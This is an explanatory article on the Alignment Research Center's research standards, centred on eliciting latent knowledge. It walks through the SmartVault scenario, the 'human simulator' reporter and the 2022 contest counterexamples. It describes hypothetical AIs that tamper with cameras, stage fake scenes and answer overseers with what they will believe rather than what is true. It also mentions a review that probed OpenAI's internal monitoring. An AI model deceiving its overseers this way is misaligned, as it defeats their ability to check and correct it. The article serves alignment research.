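# How the Alignment Research Center has defined success, from eliciting latent knowledge to heuristic explanations (2021 to 2026)

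## What ARC is and why it reasons from the worst case

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is a small non-profit in Berkeley, California, that does mostly theoretical research on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act as people intend. Paul Christiano founded it in 2021 and returned as executive director in 2026. According to his profile (*Paul Christiano*) at MATS, a mentoring programme for alignment researchers, he earned a doctorate in statistical learning theory from UC Berkeley and then ran the language model alignment team at OpenAI. In *AMA*, an online question-and-answer session in spring 2021, he said he left OpenAI largely to work on more conceptual and theoretical questions. *Announcing the alignment research center* (27 April 2021) gave intent alignment as the new group's subject. Christiano had already distinguished intent alignment from competence in *Current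 work in AI alignment* (2020). A system is intent-aligned if it is trying to do what people want, even if it does so badly.

ARC began as a theory group. When it published *ARC is hiring!* in early 2022, it had two research staff, Christiano and Mark Xu. That year it also hired Beth Barnes and started a separate team, ARC Evals, whose work METR (2023) describes as exploratory and focused on independent evaluation of the most advanced AI models. ARC Evals announced in September 2023 that it would leave ARC, and in December it became its own non-profit, METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research).

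METR studies existing AI models. In 2026 it published summaries of its pre-deployment tests of GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, and one of its staff spent three weeks with a colleague from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, looking for weaknesses in OpenAI's internal monitoring. ARC's theorists want training methods that would still work on models far more capable than today's, however those models work internally. Their daily work looks more like mathematics than testing. *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025), a visitor's account of two weeks there, describes colleagues arguing at a whiteboard over combinatorics problems.

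### Networks, loss and training

A neural network is a long series of simple arithmetic steps that turns an input, such as a sentence or an image, into an output. The result depends on many adjustable numbers called weights. A loss function measures, as a single number, how badly the network does on a set of examples. The usual way to lower the loss is gradient descent, which calculates whether a small increase or decrease in each weight would reduce the loss, shifts all the weights slightly in those directions, and repeats this many times. If θ stands for the weights and L(θ) for the loss, each step replaces θ with θ − η∇L(θ), where ∇L(θ) lists the slope of the loss for each weight and η sets the size of the step.

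The examples come from an input distribution, which is the set of possible inputs and how often each occurs. The distribution changes when a network receives a different mix of inputs in use than it did in training.

Such changes matter because the loss measures behaviour only on the training examples. Two networks can have the same training loss and behave quite differently elsewhere, and the procedure does not guarantee which one training will produce. One might answer questions truthfully in general, while the other might give whatever answer looks true to the people checking. As long as the checkers make no mistakes, no training example distinguishes the two. ARC's first report, *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), is about this problem of getting a model to report what it knows when its overseers cannot check the answer.

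### A plausible story of failure

Most techniques for avoiding bad outcomes depend on what networks tend to learn and how they generalise, and nobody knows this for future systems. Christiano wanted a method that would work however the facts turned out. He set out his approach in *My research methodology* (2021), which calls an AI "egregiously misaligned" if it strategically deceives people and resists their attempts to correct it. He was looking for an algorithm for which nobody could tell a plausible story of how it leads to such an AI. One plausible story is enough to reject an algorithm, even if the events in it are unlikely.

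Christiano's simplest example concerns human feedback. A system learns to predict what its cameras will show after any sequence of actions. People rate the predicted videos, a second model learns to imitate their ratings, and the system then searches for plans that this second model would rate highly. If the predictive model understands the world better than the raters do, some plans will gain influence over the world through steps that the raters cannot see or follow. That influence could be used to tamper with the cameras so that they show a staged scene, which can look better than any future that could really happen. The search therefore settles on a plan to stage such a scene. Christiano thought this was pretty likely to happen eventually, though far from certain. He rejected the algorithm regardless of the odds, because he could find no contradiction between the story and anything he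 knew about the world, and he looked for another algorithm.

Much depends on what "plausible" means. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, asked Christiano in the comments how he decided that a failure story was compelling enough to act on. Christiano replied that a story counts as plausible until someone shows it isn't, a standard he called "a pretty low bar".

Failure stories sometimes fall below this standard. He told one about imitative generalization, a proposal to search for a model of the world that people can understand and use to make predictions themselves. In his story, an AI predicted everything by simulating physics at the level of atoms, so its model contained nothing a person would recognise. He found the story inconsistent, because a computer cannot run a detailed simulation of a world that includes the computer. But an AI could still use a coarser model that was just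 as alien to people, so the proposal faced the same problem.

When a story survives this scrutiny and Christiano sees no better algorithm, he may add an explicit assumption about the world and discard the stories that violate it. ARC's "worst case" is therefore the worst case consistent with the assumptions it is willing to make, and depends partly on judgement.

Christiano and colleagues gave two reasons for holding a method to this standard. The first is that a method that works on AI of roughly human ability might stop working soon after AI passes that level, for instance because it relied on people being able to catch the AI's mistakes. Warning signs might appear only when the danger was very close, and there might be no time to invent a replacement. The second is that it is often easier to think of one way an algorithm could fail than to find out how it behaves in practice, so a researcher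 can go through many ideas on paper in the time it takes to build and test one.

Christiano put the chance of finding a strategy that survives at 25 to 50 per cent. He also thought there was perhaps an even chance that no big theoretical insight was coming and only experimental work would matter, so he wanted theoretical and experimental work to go on at once. Even if every algorithm failed, he thought the failure stories might still combine into a general account of why alignment is hard, or of which extra assumptions any solution would need.

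### What the method can miss

The main drawback of reasoning from the worst case, which ARC acknowledges on its website, is that it may "completely miss strategies that exploit important structure in realistic ML ...". An earlier copy of the page includes the same warning, although ARC has since rewritten the paragraph on its current projects.

Reasoning from the worst case can rule out methods that would always work in practice. Suppose that in every large network anyone ever trains, truthful answers are easier to learn than merely convincing ones. A method that relied on this would work every time, but ARC would still reject it because one can describe a network in which convincing answers are easier to learn. Gradient descent does not search for the worst possible network, and a possible failure may be so rare that it never happens. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who examine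 trained networks to find out how they compute their outputs, mostly take the opposite approach. They start by studying the structure of present networks and aim to extend what they learn as models grow.

Christiano answered the related complaint that his stories involve absurdly simple minds, such as one that only simulates physics. He expected powerful networks to contain pieces of simple reasoning among much else, and he knew of no alignment scheme that works because a network is complicated. He argued that if a method fails on the simple case, there is little reason to trust it on the complicated one. This is a fair reply to the charge of unrealism, but a weaker response to the drawback that ARC names. Real networks could share some helpful regularity unrelated to their complexity, and only someone who studied real networks would find it.

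### The demand to be competitive

Christiano also rejects any algorithm if he can tell a story in which it is uncompetitive with an "unaligned benchmark", the system that developers would get if they trained for performance and ignored alignment. This requirement rules out ways of avoiding misaligned AI such as building no AI at all.

Christiano and colleagues asked that a solution use only slightly more computation than training this benchmark, and ideally that the extra computation scale sublinearly. The natural reading is that if training the benchmark takes computation C and training the aligned version takes C + t(C), the ratio t(C)/C should shrink towards zero as C grows. In their full statement of the problem, the finished model must also run in about the same time as the benchmark and do the original task about as well, with a similar loss.

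This extra cost is usually called the alignment tax. EA Forum's *Alignment tax* credits Christiano with distinguishing between getting developers to pay the tax, through persuasion or coordination, and looking for algorithms that reduce it. ARC works on reducing it. The concern, as its 2021 report explains, is that if AI systems that choose plans nobody can understand turn out to be very effective, someone will have a strong incentive to build them and may deploy them despite the risk. A safe method that cost a hundred times as much would do little to dissuade that person.

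The demand matters in Christiano's failure story for iterated amplification, a proposal in which AI assistants help people judge another AI's plans by breaking the judgement into smaller parts. In the story, the AI finds an excellent model of the physical world through a search so large that no team of assistants could retrace it piece by piece. Developers who distrust the model and leave it unused fall behind those who use it, but those who use it risk a plan that makes their cameras show a false picture, with no way to notice. If falling behind didn't matter, leaving the model unused would be a perfectly good solution.

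How small the tax must be is less clear. Christiano wrote in 2021 that it matters a great deal whether aligned training costs 1.01 or 101 times as much, and that researchers would have to measure this. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, which the Alignment Research Center published in 2026, a researcher writing in a personal capacity hopes for "a manageable alignment tax". This is looser than "a small amount more", and neither phrase includes a number.

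### Three kinds of standard

Since 2021, ARC has judged its work by three kinds of standard: that no one knows of a counterexample, that a formal conjecture is true, and that a method scores well on a benchmark. These standards differ a good deal in what they can establish.

ARC uses "counterexample" to mean a consistent and possible scenario in which a proposal gives a clearly bad result. A single counterexample refutes the claim that a method works in every case, but does not show that the scenario will ever arise. Failing to find one is much weaker evidence, and its strength depends on who has looked and for how long. At best, Christiano expected convincing arguments and some years of failed attempts to break the proposal, rather than a proof of safety. Experiments might still reveal a problem that nobody had foreseen. Christiano and colleagues compare the role of their method to that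 of proof in theoretical fields or experiment in empirical ones. The comparison is a little generous, because a mathematician can check a proof line by line, while two careful people may disagree about whether a scenario is plausible.

Christiano hoped that a precise problem lay behind the imprecise one, and the history of cryptography encouraged him. Early cryptographers also worked by telling stories about how an eavesdropper might learn something about a secret, and only gradually arrived at formal definitions of security. He admitted that the parallel is limited, because nobody can write down every detail of a story about the world, whereas a computer scientist who suspects that an algorithm is slow on a certain network of points and lines can write down the whole network.

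Once everyone accepts the definitions in a formal conjecture, they no longer have to argue about plausibility. A proof covers every case in the statement, including those nobody has thought of, and a valid counterexample refutes the conjecture. But a theorem about networks with random weights may be correct and still be uninformative about trained networks, and a definition can leave out the problem that worried people in the first place. A conjecture can also stay open for decades, and several of ARC's ideas have not yet been turned into conjectures that can be tested this way. ARC's current work centres on the matching sampling principle, roughly the claim that one can estimate a network's behaviour from its structure at least as accurately as by running it on random inputs for the same computing time. The estimate has to be "mechanistic", and *A Mike's-Eye View* acknowledges that ARC has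 no clear definition of that word. Versions of the principle that fix one type of network and one quantity to estimate are easier to state precisely.

A measured benchmark needs a task, a score and a rival method. It can show that a technique works on real computations, and by how much, and it can provide hard-to-dispute evidence against a theory. For example, *A bird's eye view of ARC's research*, a 2024 overview from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), describes attempts to estimate how often small language models produce very rare outputs. The method based on ARC's theory beat random sampling, but not methods that search directly for inputs that trigger the rare output. More recently, ARC opened a public contest with AIcrowd, a machine-learning competition platform, to improve on ARC's algorithms for estimating the behaviour of random networks.

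A benchmark can't show how a model behaves on cases outside it, which matters most when failures are rare but catastrophic. If a model passes n random tests without a failure, we can say with 95 per cent confidence only that it fails on fewer than about 3/n of such inputs. Showing that the failure rate is below one in a million therefore takes about three million tests without a failure, and a model failing at that rate would still fail about a thousand times in a billion uses. *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* sets the target at something like 10⁻³⁰, which no amount of testing could confirm. An argument from the model's structure might establish such a low rate. If a catastrophe requires three conditions at once, each with a probability below 10⁻¹⁰, and the three are independent, then its probability is below 10⁻³⁰. This bound depends on the conditions being independent, which ordinary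 tests could hardly check because they would almost never show even one of them.

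## The 2021 report's problem and its test for a solution

ARC first applied its no-counterexample standard to eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), which means getting a model to report what it knows. Christiano and colleagues introduced the problem in December 2021 with the SmartVault, an imaginary building that protects a diamond from thieves. The vault has a camera and many actuators, devices that act on the room. An AI operates the actuators because the owner does not know how to combine them to stop a clever thief.

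The AI works like the one in Christiano's story about staged scenes. Its core is a predictor that takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and forecasts what the camera will show. The system then searches for the actions whose forecast people would rate highest. Those actions might leave a convincing fake on the pedestal or put a picture of the diamond in front of the lens, and the forecast video would look just as good as if the diamond were safe.

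The owner could add cameras that watch one another, or send someone in to look. Christiano and colleagues thought this sensible but did not want to rely on it. Extra sensors might stop working against a sufficiently capable AI, and the owner would have to keep buying equipment to protect the diamond from the vault's own control system. In the worst case, the AI could incapacitate the visitor and write the visitor's report itself.

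They preferred to ask the AI. To forecast correctly what the camera will show after someone tampers with it, the predictor has to account for the tampering, so its computation should somewhere include the fact that the diamond is gone. If the owner could ask "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" and get an honest answer, a "no" would be enough to discard the plan, even if the owner didn't understand how the theft worked.

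### Training on easy questions

The answers would come from a reporter, an extra part of the network that reads the predictor's internal computation. The obvious way to train a reporter is on questions that people can answer with confidence. In the training cases, a weak AI operates the vault with plans simple enough for people to follow from the video and the list of actions. It sometimes tampers with the camera, but only clumsily. People label these cases, and the reporter learns to match their labels. The developers then hope that the reporter will still answer correctly when a stronger AI makes plans that nobody can follow.

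This baseline strategy is plausible because the predictor has already inferred what is going on, and the most natural way to answer questions may be to put that into words. But ARC's method required Christiano and colleagues to look for a possible case in which the strategy fails.

For their test case they assumed that the predictor reasons with a Bayes net. This is a diagram in which each node stands for some fact about the world, such as whether the diamond is in the room or what the voltage on a certain wire is, and arrows show which facts depend directly on which. Each node has a probability for each of its values, given the values of its parents (the nodes with arrows pointing to it). Multiplying these together gives the probability of any complete state of affairs:

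P(x₁, …, xₙ) = ∏ᵢ P(xᵢ | parents of xᵢ)

The predictor makes a forecast by fixing the nodes for the footage so far, v₁, and for the actions, a. It then computes the probability of each combination of values for all the other nodes, and outputs the probabilities for the later footage, v₂. In this test case, the people who label the data reason with a different Bayes net. They see v₁, a and v₂, and infer the values of the other nodes in their net.

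### Two reporters with the same loss

The developers want the reporter to be a direct translator, which converts the predictor's inferences into human concepts. The human's net might have a single node for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the SmartVault" or "inside a robber's pack". The predictor's net might have a node for every position in space, recording what is there. The direct translator searches these positions for the diamond and sets the human's node accordingly. It computes h = f(z), where z stands for the predictor's hidden nodes, h for the human's, and f for the correct translation.

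Training could also produce a human simulator, which does not use z. It calculates what a person who saw v₁, a and the forecast v₂ would conclude, P_human(h | v₁, a, v₂). The table shows how each reporter would answer the question "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?"

| What happens | Who can tell | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays put (in training) | Predictor and people | Yes | Yes |
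| A thief takes it and covers the camera clumsily (in training) | Predictor and people | No | No |
| A thief takes it and leaves a perfect fake (after training) | Predictor only | No | Yes |

The training loss penalizes differences between the reporter's answers and the human labels. In the training cases, people can see what is happening, so their beliefs are true. The direct translator, which gives the true answer, and the human simulator, which gives the answer a person would give, therefore agree on all of these cases. They have the same loss, and more data of the same kind would not separate them. Which one gradient descent finds must depend on something other than the labels, perhaps on which is simpler to build. Christiano and colleagues did not claim that it would find the human simulator, but they rejected the baseline because it could.

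Labelling mistakes make training favour the human simulator over the direct translator. If people mislabel 20 examples out of 10,000, a perfect human simulator reproduces all 20 mistakes, while the direct translator disagrees with the labels 20 times. The 2021 analysis mostly assumes error-free labels, because the problem looked hard enough without errors and a method that reliably found the direct translator from perfect labels would probably tolerate a few bad ones.

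A real network is unlikely to be one big Bayes net. Christiano and colleagues expected something messier, with shortcuts and different models for different situations. As in Christiano's earlier reply about simple minds, they doubted this would make honesty easier to learn, though it might delay the point at which a method fails. As a caricature, they imagined a method that works on pure Bayes nets of up to 10⁹ parameters and on messy networks of up to 10¹², because most of the parameters in a messy network are used for other things. The argument also didn't depend on Bayes nets in particular. *Prizes for ELK proposals*, the Alignment Research Center's early 2022 invitation for outsiders to propose strategies, mentions that ARC used other test cases too, such as a predictor that makes deductions from premises generated by a neural network.

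These steps make up one round of ARC's research game. The builder proposed the baseline, and the breaker replied with the Bayes nets. The builder then described the reporter that training should find in that scenario, and the breaker described a worse one that training might find instead. The builder could still have asked the breaker for more details to expose a contradiction in the scenario. No contradiction appeared, so the builder had to propose a new strategy. Most of the 2021 report consists of further rounds of this game.

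### What a solution has to deliver

The vault illustrates a problem that Christiano and colleagues also stated in general terms. They start from the unaligned benchmark, which consists of an architecture M_θ, a loss ℒ(M_θ), and an optimisation algorithm that selects weights θ* to make the loss small. The loss might measure how well the network predicts videos or human labels for images, or how well it performs on a task with rewards.

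Anyone proposing a solution must supply a modified architecture, M⁺, which has the same inputs and outputs but can also answer a question Q in natural language once it has produced everything else. They must also say how to train M⁺ with a similar amount of computation. They may optimise a new loss from the start, or train the benchmark first and fine-tune it afterwards. The trained model then has to meet three conditions:

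1. It runs in about the same time as the benchmark.
2. When nobody asks it a question, its loss ℒ is about the same as the benchmark's.
3. When someone asks a question Q, it does not give an answer A that it unambiguously "knows" is worse than some other answer A′.

Without the requirement of similar loss, a network could pass the test by forecasting nothing. It would have no knowledge, so it could never give an answer that its own knowledge showed to be worse than another. The requirement rules this out because a model that forecasts as well as the benchmark must have whatever knowledge good forecasting takes.

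The condition on answers requires the reporter to be honest but does not require it to be accurate. If a thief fools the predictor as well as the owner, a reporter that says the diamond is safe still meets the condition, even though the owner loses the diamond. A solution to ELK would give people access to what the model knows, which could be less than they need. The condition on answers is also the only one of the three that developers cannot check by ordinary measurement. They can time a model and compute its loss on test data, but they have no comparable way to find out what it knows.

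### What the breaker has to show

To win a round, the breaker must describe a case in which the model gives a bad answer despite knowing better. Christiano and colleagues split this into three claims: the model understands the question, its answer is unambiguously wrong, and it knows its answer is wrong. A model understands the words well enough if it can predict how people would answer almost any hypothetical question about diamonds and rooms. The best sign that it knows its answer is wrong is that it correctly predicts the visible consequences of an event while denying that the event happens. For example, the vault's AI might predict that the camera will show a diamond because it is going to put a fake there, yet report that the real one has not moved. The breaker could then make all three claims.

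An appendix gives a stricter checklist, which ties knowledge to the model's loss. The disputed fact, Z, is here whether the real diamond is on the pedestal. Z must have observable effects that people roughly understand. It must also matter for the model's original task, so that a different Z would have made the best output quite different. Some feature of the model's computation must reliably track Z, and this tracking must be part of the reason the model's loss is low. The same feature must also help in the disputed case, meaning that the model's output must get a much lower loss than it would have if the model's stated answer had been correct.

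Suppose the fake scatters light slightly differently from the diamond, changing a few pixels in a way no viewer would notice. A predictor that gets those pixels right is more accurate than it would be if it predicted the image of the real diamond, and it can do this only because something inside it represents the swap. If the reporter still answers that the diamond is safe, the case satisfies the checklist.

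Christiano and colleagues thought that a case meeting all these criteria would be compelling evidence against a proposal, but they did not offer the criteria as a definition. They allowed that a breaker might meet every criterion with a model that, intuitively, did not really know the answer, and that the builder could then argue this.

### Only narrow questions count

The breaker is not allowed to win with a borderline case. Christiano and colleagues limited themselves to "narrow" elicitation, which covers questions that already mean something to people and have a clear right answer for anyone who understood what was going on. A thief who quickly swaps the diamond for a fake and runs off with the original has clearly committed a robbery. It is unclear whether someone who replaces the diamond's atoms one by one with new carbon over many years has done so, and a reporter does not fail the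 test by leaving this out.

In the 2021 report, the boundary depends on why things look normal. Suppose a person wants to know whether a chair is the same one as a minute ago. If nothing has happened to it, the reporter should say yes, even though the predictor may represent the world as constantly changing physical fields with no lasting chair. If someone has secretly swapped the chair for a lookalike, the claim that it looks the same because nothing has happened to it is plainly false under any philosophical account of a chair's identity.

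The same approach allows a reporter to leave out a lot. If tiny machines in Bob's brain make him say "seven" when Alice asks for a random number, the reporter may attribute the answer to chance, because people have no better explanation of an ordinary random choice. But if the machines make him say "Paris" when she asks for the capital of France, the reporter must not explain that he learned it at school. Some human concepts are too muddled to test. If the overseers believed that miasma, or bad air, causes flu, ARC would not accept a wrong answer about miasma as a counterexample.

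Christiano and colleagues thought there was a good chance that narrow elicitation would be enough to deploy powerful AI safely. If AI systems keep people safe and give them room to become wiser, people can leave the harder questions about what they want until later. If someone looking at a forecast has to wonder whether the people in it still count as alive or healthy, something has already gone wrong, and the plan can be rejected without settling that question.

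This hope rests on further assumptions that a solution to narrow ELK would not establish, and they listed several of them. It must be fairly easy to keep people safe and reasonably happy while an AI pursues complicated plans to gain influence. People must accept a future in which AI systems mostly wait for them to make up their minds. They must also reason sensibly as they hand decisions on to their later selves, since small errors at each step could add up.

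### Knowledge without a definition

The whole test depends on the word "know", which Christiano and colleagues had not formally defined. They did not expect to have a formal definition until someone solved the problem, and wrote that until then "the ultimate arbiter is human judgment". They also had no general account of f, the correct translation from the predictor's net to the human's, or of why such a function should exist.

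They replied that none of the failures so far had depended on how knowledge is defined. Nobody needs a theory of knowledge to see that an AI which plans to put a fake on the pedestal, and predicts the video accordingly, knows that the fake will be there. They would count it as significant progress if a proposal did so well that people started arguing about whether the model "really knew".

This is a good defence of the test as a way to reject proposals, because the breaker can pick the clearest case available, so vagueness at the edges of "knowledge" does little harm. It is a much weaker defence of the test as a way to accept a proposal. To accept one, people have to be satisfied that no possible model would knowingly give a worse answer. That includes models that represent the world in ways nobody has words for, which people have the least basis for judging.

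ARC soon met this difficulty in its own prize contest. It warned entrants that the "rules of the game" were not fully precise, and in *ELK prize results* it admitted to "many fuzzy judgment calls" and to slightly different standards in the two halves of the contest. But ARC was deciding which of many ideas deserved a prize, which is a fuzzier question than whether the human simulator gives a false answer about a diamond.

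Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, supplied a formal definition. They describe the world with a causal influence diagram, a Bayes net with extra nodes for an agent's decisions and its rewards. The agent has its own version of the diagram, M_A, which represents its beliefs. When someone asks about a variable Y, the answer y is honest if no other value is more probable by the agent's own lights:

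P(Y = y | what the agent observes) ≥ P(Y = y′ | what the agent observes), for every value y′, with probabilities taken from M_A

An honest agent can be wrong under this definition. A football referee who trusts a normally reliable linesman and repeats his mistaken offside call has answered honestly but not truthfully. ARC's condition likewise allows for ignorance.

Their theorems concern "robustly capable" agents, which act optimally however the environment shifts. If the evaluator makes mistakes during training that an agent can learn to predict, every robustly capable agent becomes an "evaluation simulator", a broader version of the human simulator. Even if the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, a training strategy that is indifferent between robustly capable agents may still produce the simulator. Friedl and colleagues give the example of a model that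 learns to judge whether code is correct from an engineer's labels. All the labels are right, but after training the model encounters bugs too subtle for the engineer to spot, and nothing in its training determines whether it will report the bugs or the engineer's opinion.

The argument about the two reporters is now an impossibility theorem, which shows that training that depends only on behaviour cannot guarantee an honest agent. Such training might still produce one, and the theorem does not cover methods that also examine the network's internals. The Alignment Research Center had already told contest entrants in 2022 that better data would probably not be enough and that they would need to "open up the black box".

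The definition also leaves out the part of ELK that ARC found hardest. Friedl and colleagues assume that the agent and the developers describe the world with the same set of variables, so every question refers to something the agent represents. In the SmartVault, the predictor and the owner have different nets, and *ARC's first technical report*, the announcement of the 2021 work, named learning to map between the two models as the core difficulty. Friedl and colleagues acknowledge this gap and ask what an honest answer would be when the variable in the question corresponds to nothing in the agent's model. That question remains unanswered, but others still use ARC's vocabulary. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026), for instance, describes its problem in terms of the direct translator and the human simulator, and proposes telling a language model during training how reliable its oversight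 is.

### Two ways to finish, and a forecast

Christiano and colleagues hoped the game would end in one of two ways. They might find a strategy that appeared to work on paper and would then be ready for experiments, or a test case that defeated every algorithm they could think of and undermined their intuition that ELK ought to be possible.

The second ending requires a counterexample general enough to change the builder's mind about the whole problem. If the breaker defeats each proposal with a scenario tailored to it, the game continues, however many proposals fail. Nobody had a counterexample that general in 2021, and *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* says that one which cleanly captured a fundamental difficulty would itself be major progress. It does not say what its three authors would conclude if proposals kept failing for different reasons and the game reached neither ending.

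They saw little sign of being stuck and were optimistic about making significant progress by the end of 2022, either in solving ELK or in understanding why it is hard. They disagreed on the odds. Christiano put the chance that ELK can be solved in the worst case at perhaps 50 per cent, and gave a 25 per cent chance of major progress within a year that would qualitatively change their view of the problem.

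The joint forecast is easy to satisfy, because progress in either direction counts and "significant" is not defined. Christiano's 25 per cent forecast is stricter, and it implies that he thought the year would probably pass without such a change. His 50 per cent estimate has no deadline. It is about whether a solution exists, regardless of who finds it, so only a convincing solution or a convincing argument that none is possible could settle it.

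The 2021 report concentrates on ontology identification, the special case in which the predictor does inference in something like a Bayes net and the difficulty lies in matching its concepts to human ones. ARC was also unsure whether this case made up 50 per cent of the remaining difficulty of ELK or 5 per cent.

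## Proposals, counterexamples and the 2022 prize contest

The baseline strategy failed because its labels record what people believe, and a human simulator reproduces those beliefs perfectly. The builder next looked for labels that would be correct even when someone watching the video would be mistaken.

### Better labels

Christiano and colleagues began by putting a trusted person in charge of the vault, who tries to fool the people watching and then labels the videos. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred discoverable weaknesses. The operator thinks of weaknesses 7, 9 and 42 and plans to use number 9. A watcher thinks of 12, 17 and 90, finds no sign of their use, and concludes that the camera is fine. A reporter that imitates the watcher gets this case wrong, while the direct translator gets it right.

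The breaker replied with a more thorough human simulator, which does the best inference it can in the human's Bayes net and so checks for all hundred weaknesses. In training, it is wrong only when the predictor itself has failed to detect the trick, and the direct translator is wrong in those cases too, so the operator's labels don't favor the direct translator. A stronger AI might later corrupt the camera's memory by exploiting a fact about transistors that no human knows, and the human simulator would not report it.

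AI assistants could try to fill such gaps by doing science and teaching people the results. Researchers have proposed several ways to keep the assistants honest, including iterated amplification and debate, in which AI systems argue against each other before a human judge. Christiano and colleagues found a counterexample even when they assumed that all of this would work. The predictor gets its knowledge from gradient descent, while people have to learn through steps they can follow, which could take more computation. For example, training a network to predict how a protein folds might take far less computation than training one that can also explain why. A solution is allowed only slightly more computation than the unaligned benchmark, so the assistants could reach that limit before people had caught up with the predictor. The bad reporter would then simulate the best-informed human that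 the assistants could produce within the limit.

This counterexample rests entirely on the cost limit, so it gives readers who reject that limit no reason to give up on debate or amplification. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) told contest entrants that it expected people could understand the missing facts with enough time or enough AI help. *Surprised by ELK report's counterexample to Debate, IDA* (IDA is another abbreviation for iterated amplification) objects that competition hardly seems to matter in the SmartVault story, and asks whether cost is the main problem with the two methods. The objection is fair to the story, since the owner of one diamond could pay more or wait, but it is weaker against ARC's broader worry about competition between developers.

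People could also let gradient descent improve their own model of the world. Imitative generalization, which Christiano had considered earlier, searches for the change to the human's Bayes net that would let people make the best predictions. If P_c(v₂ | v₁, a) is the forecast people would make after adopting a change c, one way to write the search is

c* = argmax_c Σ log P_c(v₂ | v₁, a)

where the sum runs over the training videos. People would then use the improved net to operate the vault and to label what happened.

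The breaker pointed out that the best net might have no node for "diamond" or "robber". People could use it to forecast the video without knowing what it implied about the diamond. Christiano and colleagues compared this to aliens who run our universe as a simulation and hand us the code. We could watch the program run and look for ourselves in it, and the right correspondence might be obvious once someone found it. Finding it this way might take a few years, whereas working out the code from scratch would have taken tens of thousands. But they had no procedure for recognising the right correspondence in any net, which was what they wanted. If they searched only for a mapping that fitted people's labels, they might get the human simulator again.

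Christiano and colleagues called this problem an ontology mismatch. An ontology is the set of things a model uses to describe the world, and ontology identification means finding how the predictor's ontology corresponds to a person's. In the standard illustration, the predictor represents the world as atoms, while people think of it as solid objects. They found this case useful for constructing examples but didn't consider it very likely. A predictor might also forecast the long-term future from alien principles about how ideas spread, without representing what any one person believes. They worried most about messier mismatches, in which people would not recognise the predictor's concepts as abstractions at all. They cited large language models as evidence that this could happen, because people could follow only some of the computation inside them.

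They concluded that better data would not solve ELK in the worst case, even if every other problem with debate, amplification and imitative generalization were fixed. An impossibility theorem by Friedl and colleagues later supported this conclusion for training that depends only on behaviour.

### Penalties on the reporter

The builder could still use information about how the reporter works. A regulariser adds a penalty to the training loss:

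total loss = (errors in the answers) + λ × (penalty on the reporter)

Here λ is the weight on the penalty. With perfect labels both reporters make the same errors, so training should favour whichever has the smaller penalty. The builder therefore needs a penalty that is always smaller for the direct translator, and the breaker can defeat the proposal by describing one possible case in which it isn't.

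Penalizing complexity is a natural way to favor the direct translator. A human simulator has to contain a model of how people understand the world, while the direct translator needs only a mapping from the predictor's concepts to human ones. But the human model has a fixed size, and the mapping can get more complex as the predictor grows. To count the people in a room, a translator might have to work up from fields to atoms, molecules and solid bodies. Eventually the mapping is more complex than the human model, even for a reporter that answers only one kind of question. Christiano and colleagues admitted that this example was unrealistic and that the physical world has finite complexity, but they thought translation might already be complicated for existing networks.

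A penalty on computing time has a similar problem, because a translator may have to read many of the predictor's 10¹³ nodes. The direct translator can save time by reusing the hard inference the predictor has already done, while the human simulator has to do new inference in the human net. This advantage would matter if the training questions were hard enough, so the breaker assumed that they weren't. Questions are easy to make hard, for instance by putting an encrypted message in front of the camera, but both reporters might fail on such a message. Christiano and colleagues thought this counterexample left much more hope than the earlier ones, and they couldn't rule out a clever dataset that would make translation faster than simulation.

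Another penalty uses the order in which the predictor computes things. The builder penalizes the reporter for its own computation and for all the computation that went into the parts of the predictor it reads. Suppose a thief puts up a fake screen and leaves with the diamond, and the screen rips much later. The direct translator can answer as soon as the predictor has represented the theft. The human simulator has to wait until the predictor has computed whether the screen rips, because that determines what people will believe.

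The breaker then imagined a more careful robber who first tampers with the camera so that it will always show the diamond, then steals the diamond only if nobody can notice. Once the camera has been tampered with, the predictor can infer that people will believe the diamond is safe, but not yet whether it will be safe. A reporter that stops as soon as it can establish either that the diamond is safe or that people will think so will often finish before the direct translator. If that shortcut ever saves time during training, the reporter can learn it.

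The direct translator also depends on the details of one particular predictor. It might check whether node 38 equals node 187, a test that would be meaningless in another net. The human simulator reads only the video, so it works with many predictors, and the builder could penalise a reporter by the logarithm of the number of predictors it works with. A bad reporter can avoid this penalty by memorising what its own predictor looks like, simulating a human when it finds that predictor, and giving nonsense answers for any other. Memorising takes little information if the predictor has a short description, and such a predictor can still take an enormous amount of computation to run, as with a few physical laws applied to a great many atoms.

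Christiano and colleagues also considered comparing the reporter's answers across inputs. If two forecasts are nearly identical but people could spot the tampering in only one of them, a reporter that mentions tampering only in that one looks suspicious. A bad reporter would have to keep its answers consistent over an exponentially large set of comparisons, and honesty might take less computation. They suspected that a consistent set of false answers always exists, since otherwise consistency checks could establish the truth, and they thought that in some possible worlds a reporter could find it quickly. They called this argument "very far from watertight".

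The breaker had offered a counterexample to every proposal, with varying confidence. Christiano and colleagues had initially thought the hard part was finding any loss function that favored the direct translator. Several of their penalties did so in the simplest cases, and they no longer knew whether they faced a fundamental difficulty or a collection of technical ones. They also left open the possibility that the two reporters could be told apart by why their answers are consistent. This idea is close to the work on heuristic arguments that ARC took up later in 2022.

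### The contest

Some people sent ARC strategies before the contest, and ARC later paid David Dalrymple, Ramana Kumar, John Maxwell and Yonadav Shavit between $1,000 and $5,000 each for theirs. Several early proposals relied on extra sensors or experiments, and ARC's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* describes how they could fail. If the owner installs a second set of sensors, a human simulator can work out where they are, predict their readings too, and give the answer that a person who saw all the readings would reach. If the owner asks what an imaginary sensor would have shown, a good predictor will detect that no such sensor exists, and its answer may be useless. An AI asked to design an experiment that reveals tampering could propose an experiment that itself carries out the tampering.

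The owner might try to catch this by counting steps, hoping that exposing old tampering takes fewer steps than tampering from scratch. In ARC's counterexample, the AI spends 10N + 100 steps tampering in a way that takes N steps to undo. If the AI spends 200 steps, the owner can expose the tampering in 10. If it spends 3,100, exposing the tampering takes 300 steps, which is more than a simple new act of tampering would need, so the most thoroughly compromised room would look the safest.

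ARC said only that these failures were possible. It did not estimate how likely they were, and it put the burden on the builder to show that they could not happen.

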